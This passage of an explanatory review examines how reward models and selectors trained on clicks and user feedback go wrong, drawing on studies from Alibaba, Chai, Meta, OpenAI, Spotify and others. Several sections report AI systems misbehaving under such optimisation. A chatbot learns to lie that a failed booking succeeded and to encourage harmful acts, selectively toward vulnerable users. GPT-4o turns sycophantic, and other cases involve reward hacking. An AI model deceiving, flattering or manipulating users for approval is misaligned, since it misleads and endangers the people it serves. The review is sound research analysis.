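Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a cruder form of weighting at Alibaba in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*. They generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and showed them alongside the human-written titles for two weeks. Models trained on products with more page views were better at picking the better title. They chose correctly in 52.3% of test pairs when trained on products with at most 100 views, 54.9% with 101 to 500 views, and 57.6% with more than 500. The test pairs all came from products with many views, so some of this improvement may reflect similarity between the training and test products.

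To judge each result, the team ran a duplicate test group with the same titles and the same amount of traffic. Each training pair consisted of a generated title that had beaten the human one and the human title it had beaten. Its weight was the product of two numbers:

- Confidence, which was 1 if the generated title also won in the duplicate group and 0.5 otherwise.
- Gain, which was the difference in click rate divided by the largest such difference for the same product, then multiplied by 2.5.

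The team used about 500,000 pairs to train the generator directly with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a method that needs no separate reward model. They then compared each version's titles with human ones on a million new products:

| Training | Products where the generated title won | Change in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| Confidence weights | 58.5% | +3.79% |
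| Confidence and gain weights | 60.2% | +4.76% |

With a million products, chance differences between products cannot explain gaps this large, although each version appears to come from a single training run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cleaner labels help, even with hundreds of thousands of pairs. Under full traffic, click rate improved by 1.11%, well below the test result.

The weights could probably be better. Suppose each group independently picks the better title 60% of the time. When the groups agree, they are right 69% of the time. When they disagree, the first group is right only half the time, so its choice gives no information about which title is better, and the pair should arguably have a weight of zero instead of 0.5. Adding the clicks from both groups and calculating q from the total would use the same traffic and preserve the size of the difference between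 the titles.

Noise can also easily create winners in these pairs. If all six titles for a product were equally good, at least one of the five generated titles would beat the human one for about five products in six. Chen and colleagues at Alibaba kept only the generated titles that won, which may be acceptable for training a generator. A selector trained on those pairs alone could score perfectly by always preferring the generated title, so it also needs pairs in which the generated title lost.

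### What label noise does to best-of-n

AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulation of learning from human preferences by Dubois and colleagues, is the best-known warning about noisy labels and selection. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) summarises the simulation as showing that with 25% of labels wrong, about the level of disagreement among human raters, best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates. Because the reward model was trained on noisy labels, true value rose and then fell as it chose among more candidates.

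It does not establish 16 as a general limit. Aouad and colleagues' law, tested with thousands of candidates, fitted nearly as well when about a third of the labels were wrong. The two results are compatible if noise acts mainly like a loss of data, which would make random noise a serious problem for a small dataset but a modest one for a large log. Flipping a third of the labels reduces a style's advantage to a third of its size, so the model needs about nine times as many pairs. Under that law, the achievable gain grows with √log M, so cutting 300,000 pairs to a ninth lowers the gain by only about 9%. Cutting 2,000 pairs to a ninth lowers it by about 16% and leaves fewer pairs than Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than chance.

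### Using an early outcome to predict a late one

A team that cares about return visits next month can train on a surrogate, an early outcome that predicts the late one. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang set out the standard method in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They use past data that contains both outcomes to estimate the average late outcome for each early result s, which gives a function h(s). In a new experiment they observe only the early results, and estimate the late effect as:

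average h(s) with A − average h(s) with B

For a job-training programme in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

The method depends on the strong assumption that, once the early outcome is known, knowing whether A or B was chosen does not help predict the late outcome. It also assumes that the relationship between early and late outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the past data.

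Selection can break both conditions. Suppose that in the past, 50% of people who clicked came back the following week, compared with 20% of those who did not. A line with click rate c then has a predicted return rate of 0.2 + 0.3c. Two honest lines with click rates of 10% and 12% have predicted return rates of 23.0% and 23.6%, which puts them in the right order. Suppose a third line is misleading, and the 20% of people who click it are no more likely to return than those who do not. Its predicted return rate is 26%, the highest of the three, but its true rate is 20%, the lowest.

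If only 2% of past candidates were misleading, the surrogate looked accurate in the old data, but a selector that picks the highest prediction from 16 candidates will send a misleading line about 28% of the time. The relationship between clicks and returns changes because the team has started to act on it. The team can discover this only by waiting for the return visits, so a surrogate speeds up each decision but doesn't help the team find out sooner that it has stopped working.

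A firm would have gained 10% fewer customers if it had optimised for clicks instead of conversions, according to an analysis that Wang and colleagues at JD.com cite.

One safeguard is to keep updating the prediction as later outcomes arrive. In *Impatient Bandits* (2023), McDonald, Maystre and colleagues did this for podcast recommendations at Spotify, to find shows that users would return to over two months. Their model combines the complete two-month records of some listeners with the partial records of newer ones to estimate a probability distribution for each show's long-term value. A bandit algorithm uses this distribution to decide which shows to explore. This approach did substantially better than optimising a short-term signal or waiting for complete outcomes.

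A podcast remains available long enough for later evidence to correct an early mistake. Most subject lines do not, so late evidence can improve the reward model but usually comes too late to help the line itself. *Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback* (2018) has a similar limit for new options, because it corrects each option's early results by the average gap between early and final results in that option's completed cases, and a new option has none.

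An early outcome can also help with sparsity if it is common enough. Bodigutla counted a suggested search as successful if the user did something useful at any point in the rest of the session, such as applying for a job. This raised the share of positive labels by 11 percentage points compared with immediate feedback. But the user might have applied anyway, so the extra labels are weaker evidence about the suggestion.

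### The Chai experiments

The chatbot company Chai has compared several surrogate signals against a late outcome in a live system that selects replies. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, had a chatbot write four replies to each message and used a pointwise reward model to choose one. They trained the reward model on signals already present in conversations, such as whether the user kept talking or pressed a button to request a different reply.

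As the training set grew from 62,000 labeled replies to 24 million, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in average conversation length, which reached about 50%. Choosing among 16 replies instead of four added another 13.6%. These gains were measured on real users, unlike the rise in reward scores in Nextdoor's best-of-5 test. But conversation length is closely related to the training signal, so the result does not show that users were more likely to return.

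A separate 30-day test examined that question. Each group of new users received one of three reward models or none, and the team measured how many came back on day 30:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

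All three surrogates improved retention, so training on an early signal was worthwhile. But the surrogate that produced the largest gain in conversation length produced the smallest gain in retention. Irvine and colleagues give margins of about 4.5 points for the retention figures. If these are standard errors, the 12.6-point gap between the first two models is about twice the standard error of that gap, while the gap between the last two could easily be chance. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with placeholders for some numbers, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

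Chai would have missed this result under its usual procedure, which was to run a retention test only if a new reward model beat the previous best on conversation length. A model that added 3.6% would not have qualified. A team that uses a surrogate to choose systems for long tests should therefore also test a few that score poorly on it.

Early retention is a similarly weak guide to later retention. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports Chai's 30-day comparison of several chatbots. Vicuna, one of the language models, started with lower retention than the baseline, but its relative position then improved faster than any other system's. Next-day returns alone would not have shown this improvement, although Vicuna would still have needed much longer to catch up with a system that mixed three models at random.

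## The view that engagement is the wrong thing to predict

Fewer candidates, better training pairs and cleaner labels all bring a selector's choices closer to what users click on, but they don't help if clicks are a poor measure of what the designer wants. Suppose Nextdoor could predict every subject line's click rate exactly. Suppose also that, for a post about a stolen bike, "Is your street next?" would get 12% and "Bike stolen from a garage on Elm Street" would get 9%. A selector using these predictions would choose the first line, even if most of the extra readers felt tricked when they opened the email.

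Enough new click data will correct an error in the reward model, but not the choice of a wrong target. If the model overrates lines that name a pop idol, users will click less than it predicts, and the new data will show the error. If the model correctly predicts that a misleading line will attract clicks, the new data will confirm the prediction, and a live test that counts clicks will also favour that line.

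### People who consume what they do not endorse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) make the theoretical case. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to think the guest wanted more.

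Their model divides each user into a reflective self, whose judgement counts as the user's real interest, and an impulsive self. While the reflective self is interested, each item on the platform is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, this interest continues with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. A visit therefore continues after the reflective self has had enough, for as long as each item hooks the user. On average:

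session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected value is negative. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 items | 7 |
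| Harder to stop consuming | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 items | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 items | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but the user gains from one change and loses from the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform's only option is to make content harder to stop consuming, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net value. If the content becomes any harder to stop consuming than that, the user abruptly quits.

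Content that is hard to stop consuming can also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p as 1.5 + 0.4p, value to the user peaks at 6, when p is 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. Value falls back to zero when sessions reach their maximum of nearly 19 items. Longer sessions therefore indicate more value only up to 11 items, and the platform can't tell from session length where that point is.

The platform in this model tries only to make users happy, so better intentions would not solve the problem. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much real content resembles potato chips. It gives some support to using return visits as a measure, because the reflective self controls them. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some net value, not how much, and people who open an app out of habit may not make even that judgement.

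### Meta's love reactions

Meta's experience shows how a real product can gain engagement while other measures of quality fall. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model as a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "love reaction", a heart emoji that users can attach to replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, but the team raised the share to 10% in its training set of a million examples.

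The predictor appeared to work very well. On later conversations, it scored a loved reply above an unloved one about 85% of the time. The team also tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had compared in live tests, none of them directly optimised for hearts. Each version's average score for its replies to 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in its live rate of hearts.

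The team then used the reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter generator. For each prompt, the generator wrote four replies, and the team trained it on the best one. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied. Each version received at least a million prompts in the live test.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
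|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The farewells came from the training data. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, as the chatbot said goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The pleasant conversation probably earned the heart, but a model that learns which replies get hearts will also score farewells higher. Training then made the chatbot say goodbye when users didn't want to leave. The version with the highest weight on hearts did this turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

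These premature farewells look like a model error, since users who have just arrived are unlikely to love a goodbye. Other faults came from the choice of what to predict. Han and colleagues noticed that the reward model gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely love them. That prediction is accurate, but a chatbot should still refuse some requests. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

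Predicting the wrong target seems to have mattered more than the farewells. With a weight of 0.3, the average predicted score rose by 33% and actual hearts rose by 28%, so the predictor was still roughly right about the total. Farewells appeared in only about 2% more replies than before. Even if each had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone, which users did reward, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. But that score came from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' judgements, so users may have minded the change less than the drop implies.

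### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a similar failure in April 2025, though its model had no obvious verbal habit that revealed the problem. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause the model's sycophancy, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

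The account is more informative about why nobody stopped the release. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users in the live test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The live test used ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that pleased people in the moment could do well on all of them.

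OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Return visits may not be an adequate measure of that satisfaction. The Decoder, summarizing *New York Times* reporting, describes a version called "HH" that won live tests because users came back more often, even though the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. If this second-hand account is right, a reward model that perfectly predicted return visits would also have scored HH higher.

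The news article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes research by OpenAI and MIT that included a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that heavy use caused harm, since people who are already lonely may use ChatGPT more, but it is a good reason not to treat heavy use as proof of benefit.

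*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that could disempower users, for example by distorting their judgement or taking over their decisions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The comparison can't show that the harmful element caused the higher ratings, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. But it suggests that a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour the harmful element.

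### Experiments with simulated users

Simulation lets researchers train a model on user approval without harming anyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave positive or negative feedback. After each round, they trained the Llama model on this feedback using KTO, a method that learns from examples individually labeled good or bad.

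"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" tested a chatbot in four situations: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions. In the booking task, the booking tool failed without the user being able to see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave worse feedback when it reported the error. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

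The chatbot could also learn to mislead only some people. In one version of the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving the others appropriate advice. Average scores would barely reveal such a pattern. A selector that uses personal data, as Baidu's does, could learn the same behavior if the generator offered suitable candidates.

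The repairs only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy task, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little difference between the original and harmful models.

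Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made their simulated users reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what optimisation can do if such users exist, but it can't show how common they are. The team argues that even a very small minority would be enough to produce the effect, which makes the result relevant to a large product even though the users in the experiment were simulated.

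In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied persuasive text closer to headlines and advertisements. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between two versions. El and Zou trained the models on the majority's choices. Their more successful method, shown below, also trained the models to predict the simulated people's reasons. GPT-4o then checked the texts for harmful content.

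| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Type of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
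| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of these six cases, but by very different amounts, and it fell in the last. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. For example, it pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populist language still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average.

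El and Zou also asked real people to compare the Llama sales pitches. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), they said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasion carries over to people. But the participants did not buy anything, so they could not discover a false claim and punish the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real feedback might therefore reduce the harm.

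As with Meta's farewells, the harmful texts explain little of the gain. Misrepresentation rose by only about 0.3 percentage points, so it could account for at most 0.3 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained. A company could therefore probably forbid clear misrepresentation without losing many sales, although GPT-4o may have missed milder exaggeration that contributed more to the gain.

### The case for engagement

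Defenders of engagement as a target can point out that every alternative is also a proxy. Paid annotators follow written guidelines and may not share the priorities of ordinary users, which was Meta's reason for trying hearts. Engagement comes from the people the product is meant to serve, in the situations where they use it.

Early engagement signals also have some connection with later behaviour. In Meta's data, users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjustment for factors such as how many prompts they had written. A similar difference in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds, and a similar difference in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. Chai found that reward models trained on early signals improved 30-day retention in a randomised test.

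However, Meta's correlation is weak support for optimising hearts. Only 0.1% of replies get a heart, so a difference of 10 percentage points is 100 times the usual rate. The 28% gain in the live test was a rise of 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts directly caused people to return, the same relationship implies that this rise would increase the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

Better evidence that engagement training can work comes from Meta's advertising business. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took past cases in which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same image and audience, and trained a reward model to predict which text had the higher click rate. They then used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter generator that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. A length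 penalty kept the suggestions from growing too long.

In a 10-week test with 34,849 US advertisers, one group used this generator and the other used one trained to imitate good advertisements. The new generator raised click rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers who used it also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which suggests that they liked what it wrote.

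This test shows that a reward model trained on old clicks can improve new text for real users, but it doesn't address whether clicks are the right target. Jiang and colleagues say that purchases are the true goal and that they used clicks because purchases are too rare and noisy. The advertisers also chose which suggestions to run, so they could reject misleading text before users saw it. An automatic selector has no such check unless the company adds one.

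Engagement and quality can improve together. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of eight new models for Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger increased engagement in week-long live tests, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of its depth. Over the project, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions also fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But the team used annotators' preferences as the main reward and gave user signals a supporting role because they were so noisy. The results are therefore better evidence for using engagement as one of several signals than for using it alone. A week is also too short to show whether users later regret the time they spent.

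### A weighted sum or a hard limit

Most defenders do not propose to maximise engagement alone, so the practical question is how to combine it with accuracy, helpfulness or safety. Suppose each subject line for the stolen-bike post has an engagement score and an accuracy score, both between 0 and 1. One option is to choose the line with the highest weighted sum, giving engagement a weight of 0.6 and accuracy a weight of 0.4. Another is to set a hard limit, rejecting any line with an accuracy below 0.8, and pick the most engaging line that remains.

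| Subject line | Engagement | Accuracy | Weighted sum | Passes the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police notice about Elm Street | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Bike stolen from a garage on Elm Street | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Is your street next? | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.73 | No |

The weighted sum picks the alarming line, and the limit picks the line about the bike. Equal weights would fix this example, since the bike line would then score 0.75 and the alarming one about 0.68. But on another post, the best accurate line might be dull, with an engagement of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.95. Equal weights would give it only about 0.63, and an equally alarming rival would win again. Under any weighted sum, a large enough gain in engagement can make up for a loss of accuracy. A hard limit rules out lines that aren't accurate enough, however engaging they are, as long as the accuracy score is right.

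Meta's helpfulness score fell even though helpfulness had more than twice the weight of hearts. Han and colleagues propose rewarding hearts only when helpfulness is already high, which would still allow a goodbye when a conversation ends naturally. OpenAI's explanation of its rollback suggests that adding a reward to a weighted sum can also weaken the influence of the rewards that were preventing harm.

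RedNote, a Chinese social platform, uses a compromise in its AI search assistant. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, multiply two numbers to get the training reward. U is a weighted average of scores for qualities such as usefulness and brevity. B combines m scores for basic requirements such as factual accuracy, each written sᵢ:

B = exp[(1/m) Σ log((sᵢ + δ)/(1 + δ))]

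reward = B × U

The small constant δ keeps the calculation stable when a score is zero. With a single requirement and a tiny δ, B nearly equals the accuracy score. In the example above, the accurate bike line would get a reward of 0.54, well above the alarming line's 0.38.

The method is still softer than a hard limit. With four requirements and δ = 0.01, an answer that completely fails one and fully meets the others keeps about 32% of its reward. In live tests, the new assistant raised RedNote's measure of useful reading by 1.03% and reduced repeat searches by 2.81%. The tests compared it with the previous production system, so these gains do not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

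Hard limits also have drawbacks. They ignore differences above the threshold, so a line with an accuracy of 0.81 can beat one with 0.99 for a tiny gain in clicks. Sometimes no candidate passes, and the system needs a safe fallback such as the opening words of the post. The accuracy checker can also make mistakes. If it passes 5% of misleading lines and a post has four of them, at least one will pass about 19% of the time, assuming independent errors, and may then win because it is so engaging. A hard limit therefore removes the need to choose weights but requires a reliable checker, which is easier to build for false claims than for lines that are accurate but manipulative.

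### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about how often users would, on reflection, choose the more engaging candidate. A company can measure this using pairs of subject lines for which thousands of live clicks have already established a clear winner. It can show a random sample of readers both lines and the full post, then ask which line they would rather have received. Because recorded clicks determine the winner, reward model errors can't explain a disagreement between the clicks and the readers' answers. About 800 answers would be enough to distinguish 55% agreement from an even split.

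The most useful pairs to survey would include the headlines with the highest click rates, because a selector picks from those. If readers usually endorse the winner but not when its click rate is extreme, engagement is a good target for mild selection and a bad one for strong selection. Surveys can serve as a check on clicks, but they have their own bias, because people may claim to prefer sober headlines they would never open, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

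A holdout would test whether the difference matters in practice. The company would keep a random group of users on plain subject lines for several months and compare their visits, complaints, unsubscriptions and survey answers with everyone else's. If engaging lines work by misleading people, their advantage should shrink as readers learn to distrust them, but it should last or grow if the lines help people find posts they value.

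*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that people adjust their requests to the model they are using, which can distort a comparison between models. Users may also need time to discover what a better model can do. Discarding the first weeks of data is a common way to remove the effect of novelty, but it can increase the distortion. The company should therefore look at how the difference between the models changes over the whole period, including the first weeks.

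Return visits alone should not decide the result of a test, since ChatGPT's sycophantic version reportedly increased them. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live conversational system whose target includes signs of therapeutic progress as well as continued use. Its developers also tracked distress and complaints during the experiment, and would have stopped it if either had risen. A headline selector needs simpler safeguards, but it would still make sense to decide before the test which harms would end it, even if engagement rises.

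## Whether comparing candidates in pairs makes the selector easier to fool

Researchers disagree about whether a selector is easier to fool when it compares two subject lines side by side or when it scores each one alone. Supporters of comparison argue that it reveals differences that separate scores miss, such as a street name that only one line includes. Critics argue that it also exaggerates differences that don't matter, such as a more confident tone, and that forcing a choice produces a winner even when two lines are equally good.

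Much of the evidence comes from prompted judges, general-purpose language models given written instructions about what to prefer. A reward model trained on preferences or clicks may behave differently because it has learned from examples which features tend to win.

Reading two candidates together is also different from training on pairs, since most pointwise reward models are trained on pairs too. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reviews research on training with pairs instead of numerical ratings and finds mixed results. Pairs helped with mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but neither method was consistently better in Atari games.

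### Evidence that comparison helps

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* tested prompted judges. A generator wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a knockout tournament chose one. Five judges voted on each match, each using a single criterion, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, to compare the two solutions. The study covered five kinds of task and three generators, and this method gave the best result in 14 of the 15 task-generator combinations.

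The table shows the percentage of problems solved with GPT-5.2 as the generator. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and HLE is a set of difficult questions from many academic fields.

| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 |
| Five judges approve or reject each solution alone | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
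| Pairwise, five votes on "which is better?" | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
| Pairwise, one vote on each of five criteria | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

Comparing solutions worked better than approving them one at a time when both methods used the same criteria. But without the criteria, comparison did worse than separate approval on all four tasks, so the criteria mattered more than the format.

The test also favoured comparison in two ways. Five judges can give a solution only zero to five approvals, so many solutions tie, and a finer score might have closed part of the gap. The tournament also used 70 judgements per problem, because five judges read each of seven pairs in both orders, while separate approval used 40.

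Some trained judges also select by comparison. PairJudge, a pairwise reward model, picks mathematics solutions by knockout tournament. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes judges trained on about 420,000 pairs to write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two answers. In knockouts among 32 answers to each question, the larger judge picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time on average, compared with 55.8% for Skywork-Reward, a pointwise model of similar size.

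Comparison alone probably doesn't explain that gap. GPT-4o, used as a prompted judge, scored only 56.0%. The new judge could reason at length, and 180,000 of its training pairs came from questions with checkable answers. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, Skywork-Reward scored higher, 94.3% to 91.2%.

*ReinDriveGen* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison of two trained models, which used the same underlying image network to judge images of vehicles in generated driving scenes. The pairwise model was right on 95% of test pairs and the pointwise model on 91%. On Upworthy headlines, however, Jung and An's pointwise model did slightly better, and Nextdoor's two formats performed about equally. Neither format has a consistent advantage among trained models.

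### Evidence that comparison magnifies irrelevant cues

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four prompted judges from the Llama and Qwen families, recording which of two chatbot answers each judge preferred. Another language model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The rewrite reversed the preference in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

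A second experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check. When two answers followed all the rules equally well, the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, even though the instructions allowed ties. When the judges scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. The team then made answers that broke one or two of the three rules more assertive. The judges became much less accurate at identifying the answer that followed the rules in direct comparisons, but remained about as accurate when scoring answers separately.

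The 35% figure comes from comparing each rewritten answer with the original, not with a neutral rewrite, so some of the reversals may come from rewording in general. But a selector that changes its choice because of harmless rewording has a similar problem.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often a prompted judge disagrees with itself. Two OpenAI models compared two good answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times, and also scored each answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons disagreed with the judge's majority verdict, and for 28% of the tasks, more than 20% did. The average scores of the two answers differed by a mean of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

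Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can create winners where the scores show almost no difference, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The significance test checked whether one set of answers scored higher across all 29 tasks, so differences in opposite directions on different tasks could cancel out. Single scores were also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If one answer were truly 0.3 points better, scoring each answer once would put it ahead only about 64% of the time. Separate scoring would therefore also be unreliable on such close pairs.

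The strongest evidence that trained judges can have this problem comes from speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges of speech quality, five of which could compare two clips. Three of those five were specially trained for the task, and the other two were prompted versions of Google's Gemini. The study changed one feature of a clip at a time and presented the changed clip and the original in both orders. The table shows how often the changed clip won, counting a tie as half a win.

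| Changed clip | Judges | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 decibels | 58% | 61% |
| Same meaning in richer wording | 71% | 55% |
| Happy instead of neutral delivery | 53% | 41% |

When comparing candidates in pairs, the judges favoured richer wording much more than people did, but they showed no consistent preference for it when scoring each candidate separately. Repeating the plain sentence or adding silence did not make the judges prefer it, so length alone does not explain the result. The human sample was small, with 15 listeners and 60 pairs, but the gap between the judges and people on richer wording is large.

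Whether favouring the louder clip is an error depends on the target. People also preferred the louder clip, so a model trained to predict their choices would be right to favour it. Huo and colleagues call it a shortcut because turning up the volume does not improve the speech. An emoji that attracts clicks without making a headline more useful would raise the same issue for a headline selector.

### Robust scores may only be coarse

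Scoring candidates separately may reduce the effect of irrelevant cues partly because the scores are too coarse to reflect them. One of the speech judges gave the original and louder clips identical scores, yet preferred the louder one when comparing them directly. A seven-point scale can similarly hide a small bias, but it also hides small differences in quality.

A reward model trained on clicks usually produces a continuous score instead. Suppose it adds 0.05 to the score of any assertive subject line. If two lines are otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the assertive one only a 51% chance of winning. But best-of-n takes the higher score, so it picks the assertive line every time. The robustness that Tripathi and colleagues found may disappear when a pointwise model produces continuous scores.

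A team could round the scores and choose at random among ties. This would stop tiny biases from deciding every close comparison, but the selector would also ignore some small, real differences between candidates.

Pointwise models also fail when the bias is large. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports four attempts to train a generator with a reward model that scored one response at a time, two of which led to reward hacking. In one, the generator answered everything with exclamation marks, and in the other, its hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. These were training experiments, so they don't show how often a selector would fail, but they do show that scoring responses separately doesn't always prevent reward hacking.

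### What the tournament adds

The way a selector arranges its comparisons introduces more errors. Suppose one of eight subject lines is the best, the other seven are equally good, and the reward model favours the best line in 65% of its comparisons, which is close to Nextdoor's accuracy on test pairs.

A knockout then returns the best line 0.65³ = 27% of the time. If the lines instead enter one at a time in random order, each facing the current winner, the best line wins 23% of the time on average, ranging from 5% when it enters first to 65% when it enters last. Picking at random would return it 12.5% of the time.

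A pointwise model with the same pair accuracy would do about as well as a knockout. If its errors are independent and normally distributed, it gives the best line the top score about 25% of the time. Low accuracy is therefore a bigger problem here than the choice between a knockout and separate scores.

More comparisons can help, but the best way to use them depends on the type of error. In the next table, matches between the seven lines other than the best one are assumed to be coin flips. In one column, the reward model's errors are independent each time it reads a pair. In the other, it always gives the same answer to the same pair, and that answer is right for 65% of pairs involving the best line.

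| Method | Comparisons | Best line chosen, fresh errors | Best line chosen, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
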